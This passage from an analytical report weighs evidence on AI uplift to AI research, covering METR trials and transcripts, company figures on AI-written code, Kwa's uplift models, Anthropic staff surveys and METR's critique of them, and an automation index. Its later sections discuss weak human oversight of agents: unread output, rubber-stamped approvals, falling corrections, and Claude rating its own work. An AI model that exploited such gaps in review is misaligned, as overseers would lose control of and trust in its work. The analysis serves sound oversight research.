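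Chan and colleagues propose a broader design that compares people alone, AI alone and mixed teams on the same AI research tasks. If AI alone did best, that would suggest more of the work could be automated. If mixed teams did best, people would still be contributing something, and the rules for how the teams work would help to show what. For example, a team can test whether human oversight improves the results if the person only checks the AI's work instead of taking a share of the tasks. Such trials are expensive because they need skilled participants, and the results depend on how skilled those participants are. Trials from different years are also hard to compare, since a new group of people will not perform exactly like the old one.

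*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested AI working alone on a much less well-defined task. Agents were given research questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They had web access and computing credits but could not see the papers' findings. According to R&D World, a trade publication, the original authors then reviewed the agents' two papers as they would conference submissions and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Their objections included weak experimental design and unsupported conclusions. Two papers are too few to support a general estimate, and reviewers who have just answered the same question themselves may judge harshly. Still, the result contrasts sharply with the fine-tuning task, where AI had a clear target.

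### Estimating time saved from transcripts

As trials without AI become harder to run, researchers can look instead at records of people using it. In February, METR (2026) published an analysis by Amy Deng of 5,305 transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Seven of METR's technical staff had produced them in January. For each person and day, Deng calculated:

time savings factor = estimated time without AI / time spent with AI

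Deng measured the time spent with AI by dividing the day into ten-minute windows and adding up those in which the person typed at least one message. Each window counted once, even if the person was running several agents. To estimate how long the work would have taken without AI, one language model condensed the transcripts and another, GPT-5, estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the same successful output. Deng told GPT-5 to ignore failed and abandoned work and time spent setting up the agents.

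The factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13 across the seven people. The person with the highest factor averaged more than two main agents running at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. Developers in METR's earlier trial mostly worked on one issue at a time, so the trial may have missed gains from running agents in parallel. But Deng regards even her own figures as a soft upper limit on her colleagues' productivity gains, for several reasons that build on one another.

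The estimate of time without AI is probably too high. GPT-5 tended to count a task as successful if the user left without complaining, and it rated each transcript separately, so it could count the same work twice when someone started again in a new session. Its estimates were also based on a general software engineer, who would be slower than a specialist. Deng compared GPT-5's estimates with 34 human ones, and GPT-5's were longer in most cases. When several colleagues estimated their own time savings for a few days, every estimate was below the calculated figure. The measured time with AI may be too low, because someone can spend ten minutes reading an agent's output without typing anything.

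Time savings estimates can also include work that people would not have done without AI. Deng's colleagues reviewed eight code changes in the validation sample from one person's work and judged that about three and a half would not have been made without AI. Those changes accounted for 47% of the time that person's work was estimated to take without AI. If such extra work were worthless, a time savings factor of 4 would fall to about 2.1. It is usually worth something, so the right figure is between the two.

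Finally, the transcripts cover only part of the day. A researcher might spend four hours coding with a factor of 4 and four hours in meetings, where AI does not help. Without AI, the coding would have taken 16 hours and the meetings four, so 20 hours' work took eight, a factor of 2.5. Deng calls the limit soft because people may also gain from AI tools that she did not track, although she doubts that this mattered much for these seven people.

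### Speed on a task and value produced

Even 2.5 would overstate the researcher's gain in this example, because it treats every hour of work as equally worth doing. METR (2026) distinguishes three measures of uplift. Uplift on old tasks is how much faster people can now do the work they did before AI. Uplift on new tasks is how much faster they do the work they choose now that AI is available. Uplift in value is how much more they accomplish by whatever standard matters to them or their employer. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, show that, if people choose their tasks well, the three are in a fixed order:

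uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

Suppose the researcher also spent half the day coding before AI. Those four hours of coding now take one, and the meetings still take four, so the old day's work takes five hours. Uplift on old tasks is therefore 8/5, or 1.6. This understates AI's value because the researcher can use the three spare hours. The figure of 2.5, which is uplift on new tasks, overstates it because without AI nobody would have spent 16 hours on that much code.

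The value in between depends on how well extra code can make up for a lack of other work. METR illustrates this with a formula in which value is the square root of the product of the two kinds of output. To maximize value under this formula, the researcher in the example would keep spending half the day on each. They would then produce four times as much code and the same amount of everything else, so value would double. The gap between the measures grows quickly as AI makes coding faster.

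| Speedup on coding | Uplift on old tasks | Uplift in value | Uplift on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 4 times | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 8 times | 1.8 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| 13 times | 1.9 | 3.6 | 7.0 |

The 2.8-fold uplift in value from an eightfold speedup is consistent with Kwa's conclusion that Anthropic's eightfold rise in code output implies a researcher uplift of more than two. At a 13-fold speedup, the top of Deng's range, the results of a study of old tasks and a study of new ones would differ almost fourfold, even if the timing in both was accurate.

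METR calls a job a "Cadillac task" if someone does it only because AI has made it easy. Building METR's own tool for drawing the dependencies between a project's tasks is probably an example. The time saved on such a job can be large while the gain to the research is tiny. For much the same reason, Epoch AI treats a similar estimate, for engineers working on OpenAI's Codex, as an upper bound on time saved. METR (2026) now also asks about speed and value separately in its surveys.

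The ordering of the three measures assumes that people know how much AI helps with each task, which METR acknowledges is a weakness. The early-2025 trial found that experienced developers did not know this. Someone who wrongly thinks AI is good at a task may spend more time on it, so uplift on new tasks could even be lower than uplift on old ones. Deng's figures would probably still be too high in most such cases, but the argument for an upper limit is less secure than the formula makes it look.

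Timing one person also misses problems that arise later or affect someone else. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports a randomized trial of 52 developers in which those with AI help understood the work less well afterwards, except when they had used AI for explanations instead of handing over the task. Weaker understanding could slow them down the next time something breaks.

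AI coding tools can also add to reviewers' work. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) examined how work changed at 718 firms that adopted these tools at different times. This is weaker evidence than a randomized trial, since firms choose when to adopt, but it covers whole organizations. Coding productivity rose more than output of finished software. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision. METR's early-2025 trial counted the time developers spent responding to reviewers, but not the reviewers' own time.

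## The share and amount of code written by AI

Trials take months and need people willing to work without AI, but software companies already keep records of their code. A version-control system stores every change with its date and author, and a code editor can log which characters a person typed and which came from an AI suggestion. A company can use these records to calculate what share of its new code AI writes and how much code each person produces.

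### What the companies count

Google Research's *ML-Enhanced Code Completion Improves Developer Productivity* (2022) put AI's share of new code at Google at 3%, measured in characters. The AI was a code-completion tool, which suggests how to finish the line or block a programmer is typing. Google Research's *AI in software engineering at Google* later defined the share as the characters programmers accept from AI, divided by those characters plus the ones they type. Pasted text did not count.

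Leaving pasted text out of the total greatly raises AI's measured share of code. *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features* (Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues, 2026) reported that over four weeks in March 2025 this share was 28.7% with pasted text in the total and 70.6% without it. These figures imply that of every 100 characters, about 29 came from AI suggestions, 12 from typing and 59 from pasting. Both shares are accurate, but someone who saw 28.7% one year and 70.6% the next would think AI's role had more than doubled.

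Google's public figure for the share of its new code generated by AI rose from 25% in 2024 to 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (Kanchwala, 2026) gives around 30% for 2025. That is close to 28.7%, the share when pasted text is counted, so the public figures may have counted pasted text at that point. But with the March 2025 mix of typed, pasted and AI-generated text, the share would still have been only 41% if AI had taken over all the typing. For the share to reach 75%, either AI also replaced much of the pasting or Google changed what it counts.

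Alphabet has changed how it describes AI's share of its code. In February 2026, its finance chief said that coding agents wrote about half of the company's code and engineers then reviewed it, as Computer Weekly reported. An agent can write a whole change by itself, so counting accepted suggestions no longer makes much sense. In July, Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, gave investors an example instead of a new share, saying that a team working on the Chrome browser was on track to finish a two-year project in three months. Google's April figure was still in use in late October, when EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) noted that nobody had measured the share for the whole industry.

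By May 2026, Anthropic could attribute to Claude more than 80% of the lines of code merged into its production codebase, meaning lines accepted into the software it runs. That share was in the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have also estimated a share of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. This broader figure is probably more relevant to AI research, which involves a lot of code that nobody keeps, but it is an estimate, whereas the 80% figure comes from records.

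OpenAI's figure is the least clear. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in spring 2026 that AI was writing about 80% of the company's code. The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* (2026) points out that this could mean 80% of the lines committed, or that AI had some part in 80% of the coding work. In June, OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reported that Codex, its coding agent, produced 99.8% of the tokens that AI generated inside the company each week. This compares Codex mostly with ChatGPT, not with human programmers, so a company whose staff wrote nearly all their code by hand could report the same figure.

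| Company and date | AI's share | What counts as AI's | Which code | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, March 2025 | 28.7% or 70.6% | Accepted characters | Code written in Google's own editor | Programmer accepts each suggestion |
| Google, April 2026 | 75% | Code that AI generated | All new code | Engineers approve it |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Over 80% | Merged lines traceable to Claude | Production codebase | Engineers direct and review |
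| Anthropic's leaders | 90% or more | Their own estimate | Scripts and experiments too | Unspecified |
| OpenAI, spring 2026 | About 80% | Unspecified | The company's code | Unspecified |

Even when engineers approve the code, their review may range from reading every line to glancing at a summary. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer also checks proposed changes before they are merged.

### When the share approaches 100%

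If a programmer writes 100 lines of code a day by hand and AI writes the rest, total output is 500 lines when AI's share is 80%, 1,000 when it is 90% and 10,000 when it is 99%. Output grows twentyfold while the share rises by 19 percentage points, so a small error in attributing code to AI or the programmer could hide a large change in output. But people tend to write less by hand as they delegate more, so the share could also reach 99% without any growth in output.

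Anthropic's own figures show how uncertain the last few percentage points of Claude's share are. If each person merges eight times as much code as before and Claude writes 80% of it, the remaining 20% is 1.6 times as much as a person used to write. Engineers who have largely handed over their coding are unlikely to be writing more code themselves than they did in 2024. The remainder is probably mostly code that Anthropic says its records miss or misclassify, including some of Claude's code and files that ordinary software generates.

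The share also doesn't measure how much direction people give the AI. AI could write 95% of the code both for an engineer who specifies each function and for one who gives an agent a goal for the whole day. Pichai said in April that Google's engineers now supervise autonomous teams of agents, according to Semafor. If so, automation has probably increased more than a rise in the share from 50% to 75% would suggest.

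A 90% share of AI-written code does not mean that engineers are ten times as productive. In an analysis, Redwood Research guessed that the productivity gain at that share would be less than twofold, because AI lets people easily generate a lot of code of little value. One reader found this surprising, since developers at good companies are still responsible for the quality of what they commit, and that quality would have had to fall a long way for the guess to be right. Data on the amount of code can help settle this disagreement.

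### Eight times as much code

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they did from 2021 to 2024. Anthropic gives the baseline as 2024 in one place and as 2021 to 2025 in another. Using 2024 alone instead of 2021 to 2024 makes little difference, because output per person was flat over those years. If the baseline includes 2025, when output was already climbing, the rise since 2024 was more than eightfold.

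The figure is a mean, although Anthropic also uses it to describe the typical engineer. A few people running many agents could pull the mean well above most of their colleagues' output. Time savings varied widely even among the seven METR staff whose transcripts Deng analysed. The mean also depends on who contributes, because Anthropic divides by everyone who contributed code in the previous twelve months. It would fall if salespeople began to submit small changes and rise if occasional contributors stopped. Kwa thinks such changes are unlikely to distort the figure much.

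Epoch AI found that output in OpenAI's public repository for Codex rose at about the same time. It had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to produce each merged change by hand, so that long but simple code would not count as a lot of work. Among 41 core contributors, days with at least 24 hours' worth of work rose from 1% of working days in the last quarter of 2025 to 8% in the second quarter of 2026. On about three-quarters of days, the total was still under 12 hours. The three models ranked the changes almost identically, but for the median change the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest, so the trend is more reliable than the estimated number of hours.

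The amount of code is also growing rapidly outside AI companies. Anthropic notes that GitHub, the largest host of software projects, received about a billion commits (saved changes) in 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026, about 14 times the 2025 rate. The world's output of useful software has probably not grown that much.

### From code to researcher uplift

The square-root rule that Kwa used to turn the eightfold rise into researcher uplift is one case of the Cobb-Douglas formula, with half of researchers' time before AI spent coding and no help from AI on the other half:

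researcher uplift = (growth in code)^(share of time spent coding) = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The Cobb-Douglas formula makes a particular assumption about how well extra code can make up for a lack of other work. Kwa tests this with a more general formula:

U = [0.5 × g^(σ − 1) + 0.5]^(1/(σ − 1))

Here U is researcher uplift, g is how many times faster AI makes coding, and σ is how easily code can replace other work. A low σ means the two are complements, like left and right shoes, while a high σ means they are substitutes, like butter and margarine. As σ approaches 1, the formula approaches the Cobb-Douglas form. Outsiders do not know g, but growth in code must equal g^σ / U^(σ − 1), so for each value of σ only one value of g is consistent with an eightfold rise.

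| σ | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.9 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.1 |

Uplift barely changes with whether code and other work are complements or substitutes, because two effects offset each other. If they are complements, researchers soon have all the code they can use and move their time elsewhere. Producing eight times as much code in so little time would then require AI to make coding enormously faster, which frees most of their day for other work. If they are substitutes, researchers move their time into coding, so a much smaller speedup explains the eightfold rise. Each extra line is then worth more, but AI has not sped up writing it nearly as much.

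The close agreement is partly a coincidence. Anthropic's figure for code growth is close to e², or about 7.4, and at that growth factor σ has, to a first approximation, no effect on the result. If output per person reached 16 times the baseline, values of σ from 0.5 to 2 would give uplifts from 3.2 to 4.9. At 32 times, the range would be 3.6 to 9.0. The method will therefore become less precise if code output keeps growing.

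The result also depends on how much of their time researchers used to spend coding. Kwa chose half because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. The same formula gives an uplift of 1.9 if the true share was 30% and 4.3 if it was 70%, a much wider range than plausible values of σ produce.

Kwa's model rules out perfect complements, where research needs code and other work in fixed proportion. Even if coding took no time, researchers could only double their other work by moving the coding half of their day to it, so they would need twice as much code, not eight times as much. Kwa also argues that σ is at least 0.5, because a lower value would require researchers to code more than 23 times as fast and spend less than 17% of their time on it. But this reasoning assumes that people write only as much code as is worth their time. If they write code because it is easy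 or fun, an eightfold rise is possible even with perfect complements, and most of the extra code would be useless.

AI may also speed up some code much more than other code. Kwa models this by dividing code into low-stakes and high-stakes work and assuming a much smaller speedup for the high-stakes part, such as 2.1 times compared with 9.4 times for low-stakes code. Across the mixes he finds plausible, uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7.

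### Wordy and low-value code

These estimates treat a line written in 2026 as equal to a line written in 2024. That may be about right for quality by now. Many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly as good by mid-2026, though some disagree. Length is a bigger problem, because AI often uses more lines than people do for the same task.

The best available measurement of the wordiness of AI-assisted code comes from METR's early-2025 trial. Ten of the developers completed tasks both with and without permission to use AI, and they added 1.83 times as many lines when they could use it. The confidence interval runs from 1.22 to 2.57, the models are old, and Kwa calls the central estimate sketchy. Dividing the eightfold rise by 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold rise and an uplift of about 2.1, or between 1.8 and 2.1 if low-stakes and high-stakes code have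 separate speedups.

Some of the remaining code does something new but has little value. Kwa's examples of such "Cadillac tasks" at METR include redoing a project's entire statistical analysis for a single sanity check. He argues that this code must be worth something, or people would not spend time on it. AI speeds up most people less than 25-fold on these tasks, so if they choose their work sensibly, the code should be worth at least 1/25 as much as ordinary code. That minimum is too low to give the estimate much support.

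Other extra work is useful but doesn't necessarily advance research. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's programming interface by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes benefit customers, but they may do little to help anyone train a better model.

Under the simple square-root formula, uplift falls below two if wordiness and low-value code together account for more than half of the eightfold figure.

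| Assumption about the new code | Growth in useful code | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|
| As good and as concise as before | 8.0 | 2.8 |
| 1.5 times as wordy | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| 1.83 times as wordy | 4.4 | 2.1 |
| 2.57 times as wordy | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| 1.5 times as wordy, and half of the rest worthless | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 1.83 times as wordy, and half of the rest worthless | 2.2 | 1.5 |

Nate Rush, Kwa's colleague at METR, considers something close to the fifth row possible and agrees that a twofold uplift is plausible, but he thinks Kwa puts too much weight on one metric. In his view, no single measure can fully capture what is happening this early in the automation of AI research. He also worries more than Kwa does about which people the average covers. Anthropic's codebase includes commercial products as well as research, and Kwa accepts that research would have accelerated less if the gains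 were mostly in other jobs.

Kwa uses the quarterly trend to argue that wordier code cannot explain most of the growth since late 2025. Code per person was 2.5 times the baseline in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8.0 times in the second. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period, and the newer models do not seem much wordier. This is a good argument, since even if the whole of the first 2.5-fold rise was padding, the later growth would still imply an uplift of about 1.8.

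The trend does much less to address the problem of low-value code, which should become more common as code becomes easier to produce. Kwa also concedes that researchers may let their code become bloated if they no longer have time to read it. However, his estimates leave out any help that AI gives with work other than coding. If AI made that work 1.3 times as fast, uplift would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, but a range of roughly 1.5 to 3 seems easier to defend. Under Greenblatt's rule for labour and compute, that range would make software progress about 1.25 to 1.8 times as fast.

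### Targets on code and data that would help

The amount of code and AI's share of it become weaker indicators of research progress if a company sets targets for them. An engineer with a target for lines of code can keep the unnecessary tests and comments that a model adds, or build features nobody needs, while somebody who simplifies a system by deleting a thousand lines gets no credit. A target for AI's share gives people a reason to use an agent even for small edits they could type faster themselves.

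Anthropic says it does not reward staff for lines of code, but Meta was aiming for a share of AI-written code similar to Google's by mid-2026, according to Semafor. Han-Chung Lee, a machine-learning engineer cited by The Next Web, argues that companies typically produce internal productivity figures to meet adoption targets that nobody can independently audit.

Google's code-completion team openly tried to raise the share of code written by AI, while aiming to keep programmers' acceptance rate for suggestions steady as a check on quality. Tabachnyk and colleagues report that reusing earlier suggestions to show them faster raised AI's share by 41% relative to its previous level. The change probably helped programmers, but the increase did not come from a more capable model.

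In a separate analysis of productivity, the same team compared about 36,000 developers who adopted an AI editing tool during 2024 with 18,000 who did not, adjusting for earlier differences between them. Adopters submitted 17.5% more changes per month, with the largest effect in the first two months. Their active coding time per change did not clearly fall. Counting changes avoids rewarding verbose code, but developers can still raise the count by splitting their work into smaller changes.

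Anthropic could answer many of the objections to its eightfold figure with data it probably already has. It could report the median for a fixed group of researchers, separate research code from product code, and say how much new code is still in use after a few months. To estimate wordiness, it could have a model remove every unnecessary line from samples of old and new code, then compare how much each sample shrank. Linking code to task trackers and calendars, as Chen and Stratton did, would show whether more code leads to more finished work.

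Records of how researchers spend their time would improve Kwa's estimate the most. The share of time they spent coding before AI is the exponent in his formula, and any change since then would indicate σ, which measures how well code can replace other work. If the share is still about half, σ is close to 1. Chan and colleagues want companies to track how researchers use their time, though they expect this data to take more effort to collect than figures on headcount or compute.

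## What researchers report and how they spend their time

Code statistics cover only part of a researcher's job, so a company can also ask its staff how much AI helps them. Staff know things that logs don't record, such as which experiments they would have run anyway. But METR's early-2025 trial showed that experienced developers could be wrong even about whether AI had sped them up.

The wording of the question matters too. Chan and colleagues suggest asking researchers, for each type of task, what percentage speed-up AI gives them, how many hours a week it saves and how far it could replace a newly hired junior researcher. The answers can be ambiguous. If a researcher who works 40 hours a week reports saving 20, they may mean that work that used to take 40 hours now takes 20, which makes them twice as fast, or that this week's work would have taken 60 hours without AI, which makes them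 1.5 times as fast. The question about a junior researcher concerns what the model could do alone, so someone who works much faster with AI could still say that it couldn't replace one.

### Anthropic's staff surveys

Most of the published survey data comes from Anthropic. OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not appear to have released comparable surveys of their own researchers.

Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reported that heavy users inside the company estimated their productivity gains, with a median of about twofold and a mean of more than threefold. The higher mean suggests that a few people gave very high estimates. Anthropic also asked whether the model could completely automate the job of a junior machine-learning researcher.

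That second question became the important one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, because the model had saturated most of the automated tests. Anthropic asked 16 staff whether Opus 4.6 could be a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffolding and tools. Five of them initially gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five, and its risk report that month then stated that no participant believed the model met the threshold. According to the system card, the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic said it expected such assessments to become much more ambiguous.

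The fourfold estimate that Greenblatt questioned comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 people across Anthropic's research teams. The median respondent thought they produced around four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI model, on the kinds of projects they would have been working on regardless. Counting only those kinds of projects is a good restriction, since it should exclude work people do only because AI has made it easy. Anthropic still expects the true gain was somewhat lower, because respondents may not have thought hard about the definition and because METR has found that developers overestimate their gains.

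How researchers divide their time is another reason to doubt a fourfold gain. If coding used to take half the week, instant coding would only double a researcher's speed on the same projects. To reach a fourfold gain, AI would also have to make the other work twice as fast. Some respondents may get that much help with reading, analysis and planning, or may have spent most of their time coding. Others probably based their answers mainly on the tasks where AI helps.

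Biased surveys could still reveal a trend if the bias stayed the same. But the rise from two to four comes from comparing heavy users with research staff in general, so it could understate or overstate the change.

### METR's criticism of the 16-person survey

METR's May 2026 *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that the survey behind the February risk report provides little evidence about the level of risk.

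One serious problem was that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 45% would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at zero. A 45% chance would be far too high for a company trying to show that the risk is very low. Based on its own trials, METR also doubted that the respondents were well calibrated. It was especially sceptical that people could judge how much a model they had hardly used might improve with better tools.

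METR considered the framing a smaller problem. The survey's title named the safety level at stake, and its opening line said that staff's answers would be one of the main inputs in ruling that level in or out. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic also followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR saw summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. Even so, a one-sided follow-up can only move the total in one direction. Anthropic could have questioned some of the other eleven, in case they had misread the threshold too.

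METR rated the small sample as another minor issue. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 respondents at random and all of them had immediately answered "unlikely", up to about 17% of the staff could still have disagreed, at a 95% confidence level. For a question like this, though, a few well-informed dissenters may matter more than the percentage.

Even after the follow-up, one of the five never directly answered the question, which left the survey with fewer than 16 clear answers. METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a negative. Anthropic wrote back that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR expected Anthropic to correct the report and prepared a second version of its review that assumed the correction. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication but did neither.

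METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Neither kind of evidence would be available for a new model that a company used only internally.

METR's most important objection may be to asking staff whether the model could replace a researcher. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analyzed the results while people chose the overall direction, progress might become much faster, yet staff could still truthfully answer no.

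METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording, details of how long each person had used the model, and either an option such as "<1% chance" or a field where respondents could enter any percentage. These changes would be easy to make. METR's own survey for its first Frontier Risk Report, between February and April 2026, asked 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers how they used AI at work. But better wording would not fix poor calibration. Chan and colleagues add that people may overrate a tool while it is new and later underrate it as their expectations rise. Researchers may also leave out a task that AI has taken over completely, because they no longer think of it as part of their job.

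Comparisons between teams at the same company may be more reliable than the estimates themselves. If safety researchers reported half the gain of the people who train new models, a general tendency to exaggerate would not easily explain the difference.

### Hours worked by agents

OpenAI's September account relied mostly on usage records. *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's researchers were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that in the same month, interactive agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Anthropic's ratio is about twice as high, but this does not show that it had automated twice as much research, because its study also covered departments such as sales and the two companies may count agent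 time differently.

An hour of agent work is also not equivalent to an hour of human work, because an agent can finish a job in that time that would take a person days, or it can pursue a bad idea and produce nothing. The ratios measure how much activity people have handed over to agents, but not how much of it was useful. OpenAI warns that overall progress probably will not grow as fast as its usage figures, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

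Wilmers and colleagues report that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produced. Employees have responded with what the study calls "meta-work", which consists of building tools that make the agents' activity visible and monitoring the agents' work. They are therefore supervising more, but they can't be reading all the output they are nominally in charge of.

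### A standard list of research tasks

Surveys and usage figures are easier to compare if everyone divides research into the same tasks. Owen's 2024 interviews were an early attempt to identify those tasks and which of them AI might take over. Two of the eight participants predicted that within five years agents would write code and run experiments from a plain description. Based on how these two said they spent their time, that could automate half or more of their work. Two others expected only modest effects, and one of them called a 20–50% productivity gain an extremely optimistic upper bound. The remaining four expected something in between.

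All eight expected automation over those five years to mainly affect implementation, rather than forming hypotheses or analyzing results. That has held up fairly well so far. The two optimists' prediction about coding came true sooner than they expected. Anthropic was reporting agents of roughly this kind less than two years later. Owen suggested measuring how much time researchers spend on each task next.

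Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposed a much more detailed list in June. The list is modeled on O\*NET, a US database of about 1,000 occupations that economists use to study automation. O\*NET itself is too coarse for AI research. Its closest occupation has 15 tasks, and one of them, "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", could describe almost anything an AI engineer does.

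Epoch AI's list has more than sixty tasks in six categories that follow the research cycle. The category for running things, for example, includes watching training runs for faults, keeping large clusters of chips working and keeping finished models available to users. Epoch AI split a task whenever AI seemed likely to automate its parts at very different times. It also made finer divisions among tasks that require research "taste", because people disagree most about those. It then rated how far current AI automates each task.

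| Level | AI's part | The person's part |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Does everything |
| 1, marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | Works much as before |
| 2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drives and reviews everything |
| 3, collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction | Makes the decisions and joins the pieces together |
| 4, leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervises, corrects course and approves the result |
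| 5, autonomous | Does the whole task | Little or none |

Epoch AI describes its ratings as quite subjective. It hopes others will use the list to ask researchers about their gains on each task, or to sort a company's AI usage logs by purpose. A list based on human work could also become misleading as research changes. For example, AI systems might never need to write a memo summarizing their findings if they can share results in other ways. The list could then include tasks that look unautomated only because nobody does them any more, and omit new kinds of work.

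### How much research Claude leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September 2026, applied this scale to the company's own work. The finding that Claude led 26% of that work made headlines (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes how Anthropic measured the automation of its AI research and development. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other internal documents. It arranged them in a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels.

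By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90%. It was not fully autonomous in any of the work measured.

The index measures the extent of automation, not speed. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, so a company could reach 100% even if people still approved every result. The index also does not show how much each task matters, and deciding which method to use in the next big training run may be only one category among hundreds.

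Unlike a survey, the index does not require anyone to imagine working without AI. But Claude helps grade its own contribution, and the figures will be too high if it overrates itself. Written records may also exaggerate AI's share, because agents log nearly everything they do, while a researcher can spend an afternoon thinking without writing anything down. Anthropic could check for both problems by having researchers rate a random sample of tasks themselves. It plans to embed outside evaluators to monitor the index and similar measures.

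The jump from under 1% to 26% may also exaggerate how much changed in six months. If many tasks were already close to the boundary between collaborating and leading, a modest improvement could have moved them all across it. Publishing the share of tasks at every level each month would show whether this happened.

In November, Benjamin Todd extrapolated the data. He concluded that Claude would be leading Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and that research could plausibly be close to full automation by the end of that year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes this forecast and notes that it agrees with other methods. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI building its own successors.)

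The forecast depends heavily on the shape of the curve. If February's figure was 1%, a straight line through February and August has Claude leading half the work by early 2027 and all of it in early 2028. A logistic curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, reaches half in October 2026 and 90% by early 2027. Todd's mid-2027 date is reasonable given that spread, but this data gives less support to his date for near-full automation. Full automation would require level 5, and Anthropic found no level 5 work in August from which to project a trend.

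### From doing research to directing it

A log of researchers' time would show most directly whether they are moving from doing the work to directing AI agents that do it. Chan and colleagues propose software that uses AI to classify what is on a researcher's screen. It would separate traditional activities, such as coding, designing experiments and interpreting data, from prompting agents, reviewing their output and debugging their behaviour. The company would publish the mean and median share of time spent on each.

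Software that monitors researchers' work would miss time spent thinking on a walk, and it could not tell whether a reviewer was careful or tired. A change in company priorities could also alter how people spend their time without any further automation. Staff may dislike the monitoring, although a company could reduce that problem by publishing only averages for large groups.

Time logs would also help to interpret data on how often people correct AI agents. Anthropic reports that for a year its staff have corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude less and less often, even on complex and open-ended tasks. On the most open-ended ones, Claude's success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another Claude model counts a session as a success if the agent clearly did the job without needing corrections. But people also make fewer corrections when they stop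 checking. If review time per task held steady while corrections fell, the agents had probably improved, but if it fell just as fast, the success rate would be much harder to trust.

A permission list would record how much human approval a company's agents need for each important action, such as changing production code, starting a training run, deploying a model or opening sensitive data. Companies already have to make these decisions, so writing them down should be fairly easy. An agent allowed to start a large training run without approval has taken over part of a researcher's authority as well as their labour.

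However, the list can make people seem more involved than they are if a manager grants exceptions freely or approves every request without reading it. A company could check for this by recording how often reviewers refuse a request and how long they take to decide.

Time logs and permission lists could fail to show when AI starts to influence the direction of research. A researcher who spends all day choosing between projects looks the same in a time log whether the options came from colleagues or from an agent. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest a short questionnaire for major decisions, such as launching a training run, dividing compute between teams or releasing a model. Respondents would report whether AI proposed the options, supplied the analysis, drafted the documents, raised a risk that changed the outcome, or made a recommendation that people adopted with little change. They would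 also report how crucial AI was and how people had overseen it. A company could add these questions to the approval forms it already uses.

The answers would be subjective, and people may be reluctant to admit how much of an important decision they left to a model. The answers would also reveal much about strategy, so companies are unlikely to publish them in detail. Still, these answers would probably give the earliest warning that human judgement was ceasing to be a bottleneck.

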